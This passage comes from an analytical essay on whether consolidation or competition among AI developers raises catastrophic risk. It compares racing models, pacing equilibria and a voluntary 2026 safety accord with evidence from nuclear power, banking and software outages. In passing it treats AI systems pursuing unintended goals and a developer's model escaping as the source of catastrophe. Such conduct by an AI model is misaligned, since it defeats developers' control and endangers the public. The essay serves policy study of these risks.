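- κ is the advantage of arriving early. Each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan's value is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner as a prize. The developers keep the rest whoever wins. Gan sets π at 50% for three developers.

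Suppose N identical developers are equally far along, and one considers taking a month longer. It accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so its delay would reduce the total hazard by a proportion V/N. A catastrophe would destroy its business, so its expected payoff would rise by the same proportion.

The delay reduces the developer's expected payoff in two ways. The developer receives its profits later, which is a proportional loss of r, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. When all the developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers this by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). A small drop in the chance of winning reduces the expected payoff by a proportion equal to Nπ times that drop, so the second loss is κπ(N − 1)/N.

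The developer therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κπ(N − 1)/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If a common rule delayed every developer by a month, the hazard would fall by the full V and no developer's chance of winning the prize would change. The developers would gain as a group if V was at least r, which is 0.25% a month. With three developers racing, the threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high.

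Two forces account for the difference. One is the shared hazard. A delay by one developer protects all three businesses, but that developer considers only its own, which raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points. Both forces grow with the number of developers:

| Developers | Threshold for accepting a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
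|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth developer makes no difference, because four are already spending everything they can on capability research. A single developer would move as slowly as a group under a common rule, because the condition becomes V ≥ r when N = 1.

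The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months. He also assumed that these companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ so that this split would be their best choice. The other percentages show how the risk would change from this starting point. They are not forecasts.

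The 6% also depends on an extreme policy, in which developers almost stop capability research and spread the takeoff over nearly six years. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, only a little lower than with two developers racing.

### Less danger, more hazards and open publication

Gan repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25%. A common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, and the threshold for a racing developer is about seven times that of the group, down from 33 times. The prize also matters less. Removing the contest while leaving the shared hazard in place closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the 75% scenario, but only 69% in the 25% scenario. These shares are lower if the shared hazard is removed first. Averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, respectively.

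Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, but his calibration fails below about 12%. At such low risks, each month of delay prevents so little hazard that impatience and the shared hazard would make developers go faster than he assumed, even without a prize. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can still accept the reasoning behind the condition, but can't use the numbers in the table.

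The table also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers, so each of four developers accounts for a quarter of it. This assumption favors fragmentation, because if any developer's model could escape and cause a catastrophe, each new developer would probably add its own hazard. Gan also considers this case, and finds that developers do not necessarily race harder as their number grows. His formula gives the same threshold, 7.5% a month, for two developers as for five. But five developers racing as hard as two create two and a half times the total hazard, and in his calculations the overall risk rises with each developer added, from one to five.

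Open publication would have the opposite effect. If every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring the danger closer for everyone by as much as it brought the profits closer. In Gan's model, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule, so many developers could be as cautious as one without merging or agreeing on speed.

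In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A developer that published its findings six months late would have a six-month lead, and one that kept its best research private would still have a reason to race. Rivals abroad could read the findings without publishing their own. The model also covers only the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, so it leaves out criminal misuse of the findings.

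### When extra resources make developers safer

Gan gives each new developer its own computing power, whereas firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Polborn's earlier model was more favourable to additional rivals, but it treated safety as a matter of restraint that used no scarce resources.

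In the newer model, firms expect achieving AGI to make them better off if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect achieving it to make them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from a different model and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

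The critical size also determines whether giving each firm more resources is a good idea. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a fragmented sector safer and a consolidated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But to use this advice, a government would have to know which side of the critical size the industry was on. That depends on how dangerous AGI would be, which people disagree about.

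Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can make the race safer by committing to more caution, because its rivals should then slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. If one of his three developers adopted the 0.06% research share, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. In some cases rivals would speed up. When N developers are nearly level, rivals slow down in response to slight restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With two developers any prize is large enough, but with three it must be more than three times that amount, and with four more than eight times. Restraint by one developer is therefore less likely to spread as the number of developers grows.

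One policy in the fixed-pool model adds a competitor: a public AI project that puts safety before speed. This project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. The effect of a new developer may therefore depend more on its priorities than on how many other developers there are.

### When two developers hold back

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. The models above are poorly suited to judging whether it could work, because in them each developer chooses a speed once and cannot respond to what the others do.

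Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The firms are in danger only while the more advanced one is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. What happens depends on the hazard the firms would face by racing:

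- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting slowdown.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace themselves.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint. In one example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but if one is determined to race, a rival with a small lead earns slightly less by slowing down (0.340) than by racing (0.345). Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, though racing can remain an equilibrium.

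Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can develop a model internally for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing may hold only if the rival can respond quickly enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot resume development once they stop. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that assumed its rival would stay at its current level. With one set of parameters, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, and two rivals would stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5.

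If firms take long enough to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for too long before its rival noticed. Disaster is then certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

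The two models differ in what a firm risks by holding back. In the model where pausing is temporary, a firm can resume development if its rival does, and this threat helps deter both from breaking the pause. In the other, a firm that has dismantled its research teams can't make that threat. Real developers could restart within weeks of a short pause, so the temporary-pause model seems closer to current proposals. A pause also achieves less in that model, because AI systems that are already ahead of safety knowledge remain dangerous while development is paused.

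Fudenberg and Koh mostly study two firms, so their results give little direct evidence about the effect of adding a third. But with fewer developers, each could more easily watch and trust the others. If each rival had an independent 5% chance of being a firm that would never stop, a developer with one rival would have a 5% chance of facing such a firm, and a developer with nine rivals would have a 37% chance of facing at least one. Required disclosure could provide some of the same benefit without mergers.

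### Races in the laboratory

Equilibrium models assume that developers calculate their best response, which real decision-makers may not do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 341 people who had played a simple AI race in an earlier experiment. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. The leader won a large prize but risked losing everything, with a probability that rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

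A model of how strategies evolve predicted 98% unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 60%, and only 2% when it was 90%. In the experiment, people's behaviour did not clearly differ between these two conditions. An opponent's last choice predicted a person's next choice better than the maximum risk did, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's decision to let firms respond to each other. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

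The people played only in pairs. Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four or five language models. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models may not have kept track of the game. A small model tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

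More importantly for the comparison with Gan, a setback in this game hurts only the winner, so the game cannot show how people respond to a shared catastrophe. An experiment on market structure would need groups of different sizes in which one player's unsafe choices could ruin everyone.

### One prize, unequal rivals

Gan's large effects come mainly from the assumption that whoever arrives first is much more likely to win a great prize. If arriving early were half as decisive (half the value of κ), the chance of catastrophe with three racing developers would fall from 75% to 49%, slightly below the 53% for two developers under the original assumptions. Making it easy for customers to switch suppliers might therefore reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. So far, several AI companies have sold similar models, but a developer whose AI could rapidly improve itself might gain a lead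 that nobody could close.

Developers could also agree in advance to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. If the developers sign before a clear leader emerges, the agreement can in theory produce full safety and leave all of them better off. The agreement is most attractive when the race is most dangerous, because each developer then gains most from the reduction in risk. A leader that was confident of winning would have less reason to sign.

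The models also treat safety effort very differently. Gan holds it fixed, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors make it compete with speed for resources, and in Polborn's model its only downside is reduced strength. Developers may respond to better safety research by going faster. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the three developers kept their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Perrow's ship captains similarly used up part of their safety margin.

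Most of the calculations also assume identical developers, so they leave out the effect of gaps in capability. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. A merger between two trailing developers could therefore make the race more dangerous, despite leaving fewer competitors, if it brought them within reach of the leader. A merger between the leader and the runner-up would be more likely to reduce the danger.

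Mergers within individual countries would still leave more than one developer worldwide. If all the American developers combined and all the Chinese ones did the same, two developers would be racing. In Gan's model, two is better than three or four, but in Polborn's it is the worst possible number. The low risk that both models give for a single developer applies only if it has no serious foreign rival and no other reason to hurry, such as the deadlines that NASA faced with the space shuttle.

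All these models deal with catastrophes that a single developer can cause, through either its own system or the winning one. None includes threshold catastrophes, so they leave out any benefit fragmentation may have in preventing them. Even if the models are right about racing, they don't show whether a consolidated sector is safer overall.

### When customers and courts reward safety

Competition can also encourage safety. A business that loses files to a careless AI agent may switch providers, but only if there is another one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. In Gan's condition, a strong customer preference for careful developers would reduce κ, the advantage of arriving early. If that preference were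 so strong that rushing lost a developer the prize, κ would be negative and competition would encourage delay.

This works much less well for catastrophes. File deletions happen often enough for customers to learn which agents cause them, but customers cannot compare developers' records on events that have never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. More competition could therefore reduce ordinary accidents while making a catastrophe more likely.

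Legal liability has a similar gap, because a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* still finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is extinction. The same failure of an AI system to follow its developer's intentions could cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and a developer that cannot tell which is more likely has to worry about paying for the survivable one. The argument is convincing only if survivable disasters are a substantial part of the risk and the company has enough money or insurance for the threat of a lawsuit to deter it.

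### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Gan, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text allows for governments to make these steps law later.

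Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race because it does not limit speed. It does not change the number of developers, the size of the prize or the advantage of arriving early, so each of three developers would still accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by about 8.3%. Turning the four layers into law would not change this. A voluntary promise to slow down would fail because each company would gain by breaking it.

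The audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety. Gan estimates that if racing developers all raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the chance to 4%. Even without such a rule, the fall of 21 percentage points is about as large as the one Gan finds when the number of racing developers drops from three to two.

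His prediction follows almost directly from the model's assumption that speed is a choice about computing power, which auditors cannot affect. A real auditor who found a serious flaw might persuade a board to postpone a release. If all the developers faced such delays, the audits could work like a weak rule that applied to everyone. Audits could also help if they let companies see one another's unreleased models sooner, since secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

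A common rule on development speed could provide much of the caution that these models predict from a single developer, while keeping the companies separate. But competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back their products, and the companies' regular meetings under the accord may already raise antitrust concerns. The rule would also need reliable monitoring, because a company could improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly speeding up while the others complied.

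## Statistical evidence from nuclear power, banking and software

The racing models predict that rivalry will make developers spend less on safety. Nobody can yet check this by counting AI accidents, but there are records of failures in some older industries from periods when they became more competitive or more concentrated. American nuclear power is probably the clearest case. Around 2000, nearly half of its reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and a few operators grew much larger.

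### Nuclear reactors before and after the sales

Until 1999, regulated utilities owned every power reactor in the United States, and few had more than one or two. Regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs and a return on its investment, so the utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities transferred 48 of the 103 reactors to independent producers, which earned money only when their plants ran. At typical prices, an extra hour of operation earned a two-reactor plant about $120,000, almost all of it profit.

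Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, looked mainly at how well the plants ran. They compared the change in each sold reactor's output after its sale with changes at the reactors that utilities had kept. This controls for lasting differences between reactors, such as size and design, and for industry-wide improvements. The sold reactors' performance rose by about 10%, mainly because their outages became shorter.

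The industry was consolidating at the same time. In the mid-1990s, the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors, and by 2009 it ran more than six others. In a 2011 draft of their paper, Davis and Wolfram separated the effects of the two changes. This was possible because some utilities had merged without leaving price regulation. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a 0.48 percentage point rise in output, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among reactors that utilities never sold, the estimate was larger and statistically significant. Larger fleets may have helped a little, because they can keep their own refuelling specialists and share good practice between plants. But most of the improvement came from the change in ownership and incentives.

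A plant that runs more is not necessarily safer. The draft also counted scrams, the sudden automatic shutdowns that usually follow an equipment fault or an operator's mistake. American reactors had 831 scrams between 1999 and 2009, about three per reactor every four years. After a reactor was sold, its scrams fell by about 30% relative to those at reactors that utilities kept. This result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.09), but it was precise enough to make an increase of more than 5% unlikely.

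Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, made a similar before-and-after comparison using several measures of safety. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers were exposed to less radiation, although the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because a safety problem could lead to a long and expensive shutdown.

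The improvement may have been smaller than this. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, so the size of the benefit remains in dispute, but none of these studies found that competition made the plants less safe.

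The owners did not choose at random which reactors to sell. Most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others were in the South. Of the ten reactors that had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, seven were later sold. Some of those seven might have recovered under any owner. Davis and Wolfram found that leaving out the long outages reduced the gain in output but did not remove it. They also point out that states usually sold all their reactors or none, which left little room to pick the most promising ones.

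More importantly, these studies cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 48 reactors would have about a 95% chance of operating for ten years without such an accident. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would still have been 91%. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of whether the sales made a meltdown more or less likely.

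The nuclear result also concerns a different kind of competition from the AI race. An independent producer earned the most by continuously running an old reactor that engineers had studied for decades. It could not capture the electricity market by starting a new type of reactor six months before its rivals. The NRC could also close a plant it considered unsafe. Hausman thinks the benefit depended on this power and might disappear under a weaker regulator, or at a plant whose owner expected to close it soon anyway.

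Frontier developers also face commercial pressure to be reliable, because customers dislike unreliable products. But an AI model can keep earning money while it makes dangerous mistakes, and no regulator has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience of deciding when to stop one. The nuclear studies are good evidence against the general claim that competition makes companies careless, but these differences make them weak evidence about a race to release a new and poorly understood technology.

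Unlike the United States, France built nearly all its reactors to one basic design. According to earlier research cited by Davis and Wolfram, this standardisation helped French operators learn faster. But a shared design can also fail, as EDF, the state-owned company that runs all the French reactors, found in late 2021. It discovered corrosion cracks in the pipes of a safety system at one plant, and by the following spring it had stopped 12 reactors for checks and repairs. Nobody was hurt, but France lost much of its electricity supply during a European energy crisis. EDF could stop the reactors because it could import power and burn more gas. A country that ran most of its hospitals and payments on one AI model might find it harder to switch the model off as a precaution.

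### Separate owners who inspect one another

The American nuclear industry had already found a way to share safety practice without merging. After the Three Mile Island accident, a panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry body to raise standards (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. By 2010, INPO was inspecting every 24 months each of 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

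INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives see them at a private meeting. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes executives with poor grades having to explain themselves to their peers, which many found more painful than a government fine.

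The book's title comes from a remark by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that utilities can make electricity in other ways, so after another serious accident the public could demand the closure of every nuclear plant, including the well-run ones. Their owners therefore had a financial reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

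American law adds to this shared interest. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a plant's own insurance covers the first $500 million of damage to the public from an accident. After that, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Act also limits the industry's total liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Peer pressure sometimes needed a regulator's backing. Rees recounts that INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management so severely that its top executives left. INPO's inspectors had understood the plant's problems, but the company took those problems seriously only after the regulator shut the plant down. When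 an official commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the hot, pressurised coolant. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage, and neither had a 1997 merger that made the plant part of a four-reactor fleet.

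It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. American reactors produced less than half their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, and they had no meltdown after Three Mile Island. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, operators gained experience, and reactors in other countries improved too. No similar group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

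INPO still shows that 26 companies can inspect one another for decades. There are far fewer leading American AI developers, so their number should not be an obstacle, but competition might be. In 1979, most nuclear utilities had local monopolies and lost nothing by explaining a good maintenance routine to a utility in another state. An AI developer that lets a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model may reveal how to build it. INPO survived when competition arrived later, but by then its members had worked together for 20 years, and they were selling electricity from old plants, with few technical secrets to protect.

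AI developers may also have less reason to see themselves as hostages to one another's accidents. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lacked the nuclear industry's incentive because everyone knew the economy could not do without banks. Frontier AI may be moving from the nuclear industry's position towards that of the banks. While the economy can still manage without it, an accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict them all. That threat becomes less credible as more businesses depend on AI. A shared insurance pool like the nuclear industry's could restore some of the incentive, because each developer would have to pay for the others' accidents. A single developer would have no peers to share a pool with or to inspect it.

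### Why economists disagree about big banks

Banking gives researchers more failures to count and many more market structures to compare. Economists have long disagreed about whether concentration makes banking more stable. *Bank Concentration and Crises*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out both sides. Large banks can spread their loans across more regions and industries and earn higher profits, and a concentrated sector has fewer banks for regulators to watch. A bank that expects good long-term profits also has more to lose by taking large risks. But governments tend to rescue large banks, which may encourage them to take risks, and their size and complexity can make them harder to oversee.

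Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, added another reason for concern about weak competition. Earlier theories mostly treated a bank's risk as the bank's own choice, but Boyd and de Nicoló considered how borrowers respond. Banks with little competition can charge more for loans. A bakery that pays 12% interest instead of 5% needs a more profitable plan to repay its debt, and more profitable plans are often riskier. More borrowers then default, which makes the bank less safe even though its managers did not set out to take more risk.

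The mechanism does not transfer directly to AI, but similar reasoning might apply. If a dominant provider raised its prices, some customers might save money by having fewer employees check the model's work. Accidents could then increase even if the provider's own testing was excellent.

In a study published in 2006, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine tested the competing predictions with data from about 70 countries between 1980 and 1997. They measured concentration by the share of banking assets held by the three largest banks, and estimated how it related to the chance of a systemic crisis, in which much of a country's banking system fails or needs rescue. After accounting for economic conditions, regulation and national institutions, they found that countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises.

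This is weaker support for consolidation than it first seems, because the same researchers also found, in *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), that banking systems were less fragile where rules and institutions made it easier to compete. A country could therefore have both features associated with stability, a few large banks and strong competition between them. Beck and colleagues concluded that concentration was a proxy for something other than weak competition. They offer suggestive evidence that it was diversification, since concentrated systems tended to have larger banks with a wider spread of loans.

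Diversification protects a bank because a drought that ruins farmers in one region may leave factories in another unharmed. An AI provider with customers in many industries has steadier revenue for the same reason. But a dangerous flaw in its model would also expose more industries to harm, so diversification, which may have made large banks safer, could make an AI accident larger.

The data are also limited because systemic crises are rare, and even 70 countries over 18 years provide only a few dozen. Countries with few large banks may differ from others in ways that the study could not measure. The study also recorded only whether a crisis occurred, not how much damage it did, so it cannot show whether concentrated systems have fewer but worse crises.

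The sample ended a decade before the financial crisis of 2008, which made many people more worried about large institutions. Taylor and Wolak give the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that bought home loans from American banks and guaranteed them. The companies gave jobs to politicians' friends and relatives, paid for favourable research and lobbied against stricter oversight. Regulators let them guarantee many loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay, and in 2008 the government had to take over both companies. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that they had contributed to it but were not a primary cause. Even so, having only two large companies to supervise did not guarantee good supervision. Two national AI champions could gain similar influence, especially if the government itself depended on their models.

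*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) gathered 598 estimates from 31 studies. Taken together, the estimates suggested little relationship between competition and stability, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others. The paper also examined how 35 features of each study's design affected its result, and found that the estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability.

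Competition could still matter even if its average effect is near zero, because opposite effects in different countries could cancel out and many of the studies measure something narrower than a crisis. The Z-score, a common measure of stability, adds a bank's capital to its profits, both as a share of its assets, and divides the total by how much those profits usually vary. It indicates how large a shock would make that bank insolvent. But a hundred banks could all have good Z-scores and still fail together if they had all lent to the same housing market. Similarly, it would be a mistake to assume that the AI sector was safe because each provider's model had passed a separate test.

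### When connections help and when they hurt

Banks also lend to one another, and these links can spread a loss so thinly that it does little harm, or carry it to every bank. Suppose there are six banks, and each can survive losing $3 million on its loans to the others. One bank fails and cannot repay its debts. The table compares the results when the banks lend only in pairs and when each borrows equally from all the others.

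| Debts that the failed bank cannot repay | Banks lend only in pairs | Each bank borrows equally from all the others |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | One other bank fails | No other bank fails |
| $20 million | One other bank fails | All five other banks fail |

If the banks are closely linked, each of the five lenders loses $2 million in the smaller case and survives, but loses $4 million in the larger one and fails. If they are linked in pairs, the same partner fails in both cases and the other four lenders are safe. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved in 2015 that, more generally, densely connected banking systems are the most stable when shocks are below a certain size and among the least stable when shocks exceed it.

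A long record of small, harmless failures can therefore be falsely reassuring, because the links that kept them small may make the next large one worse. Back-up arrangements between AI providers could have this effect. Suppose that five equal providers can each handle a quarter more traffic than usual. If one stops, the other four can just serve its customers. If two stop, the remaining three each face two-thirds more traffic than usual and may become overloaded too. They could prevent this by turning some customers away, but they would have to decide beforehand whose requests to refuse. Central banks can lend to banks in an emergency, but nobody holds a similar reserve of computing power for AI providers.

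### From Windows worms to the CrowdStrike failure

Software can fail in many places at once because they all run the same code, whereas a failure in bank lending usually spreads from one firm to another. In September 2003, after the Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers around the world that summer, seven security experts warned about Microsoft's dominance in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They compared the near-universal use of Windows to a farming monoculture and argued that one attack could disable much of a country's critical infrastructure. They urged governments to treat competition policy and security policy as connected. Dan Geer lost his job over the report, according to EDRi, a European digital rights group. His employer said that he had not obtained its approval.

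The report argued by analogy, and no count of failures could have tested its argument properly. Windows suffered more attacks than its rivals, but there are at least three possible reasons: it was less secure, attackers preferred a target with more users, or security researchers looked at it more closely. If half of Windows users had moved to another system, attackers might have written two worms instead of one.

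Microsoft later showed that a dominant supplier can add some variety itself. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes the company's announcement that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code so that it differed between computers. An attack that needed a piece of code to be in a particular place would then fail on most of them. Geer felt vindicated, but the change weakens the case for breaking up the supplier, because it reduced a shared weakness without reducing Microsoft's market share. AI providers could try something similar by serving customers several differently trained versions of a model, although nobody knows how different the versions would have to be.

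The best-measured failure of shared software was an accident at CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the fault had already affected 8.5 million devices. Many would not restart until someone deleted a file from each by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

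CrowdStrike's investigation found that the update required the software to check 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have touched. An automatic checker should have stopped the update, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21. This was a common-mode error of the kind Scott Sagan described in nuclear security, because the safeguard and the product shared a false assumption.

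Microsoft's figure amounted to less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. A threshold catastrophe might therefore require the failure of a much smaller share of deployments than "large" suggests, if critical services depend on them. Market share is also a poor warning sign. CrowdStrike had several strong competitors, and a regulator who looked only at concentration would have had little reason to worry about a company whose software ran on so few Windows computers.

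How the update spread mattered more than the number of suppliers. CrowdStrike let customers stay on an older version of its main program, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once, including those who had chosen to wait. It sent such updates quickly because they described new methods of attack. After the outage, it began releasing them in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Apple and Linux computers with CrowdStrike's software kept working, so organisations with a mix of systems had some protection even with only one security supplier.

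Customers did little to punish CrowdStrike, which reported a few months later that it was still keeping about 97% of its existing subscription revenue. Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued for losses of around $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Most AI providers' contracts also limit their liability. If courts uphold such limits, a provider could cause large losses and pay for only a small part of them, however many rivals it has.

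### Shared software without a dominant company

Software can also be a monoculture without a dominant company. An estimated 70% of websites depend on PHP, a free programming language. If someone discovered a critical flaw in PHP, attackers could try to exploit it across much of the web before website owners had installed a fix. The damage would depend partly on how much the servers differed, because some flaws work only on servers configured in a particular way.

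Updates reach users much faster with CrowdStrike's software than with PHP. CrowdStrike could update millions of computers within minutes, so its mistake spread quickly, but an urgent fix would have spread just as fast. PHP's developers can only publish a fix and wait for thousands of hosting companies and site owners to install it. That delay would be dangerous if attackers already knew of a flaw, but it also prevents a bad PHP update from stopping 70% of websites in an hour.

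Frontier AI includes both arrangements. A provider that runs a model in its own data centres can change it for every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike could with its software. Developers of open-weight models are in a position more like that of PHP's developers. They cannot repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and thousands of companies may be running the same flawed model without sharing a supplier. AI models are also harder to repair. A programmer could correct CrowdStrike's mismatch by changing a few lines of code and then check that the crash had gone, but a developer that retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour may not know whether the retraining has worked or whether it has introduced another.

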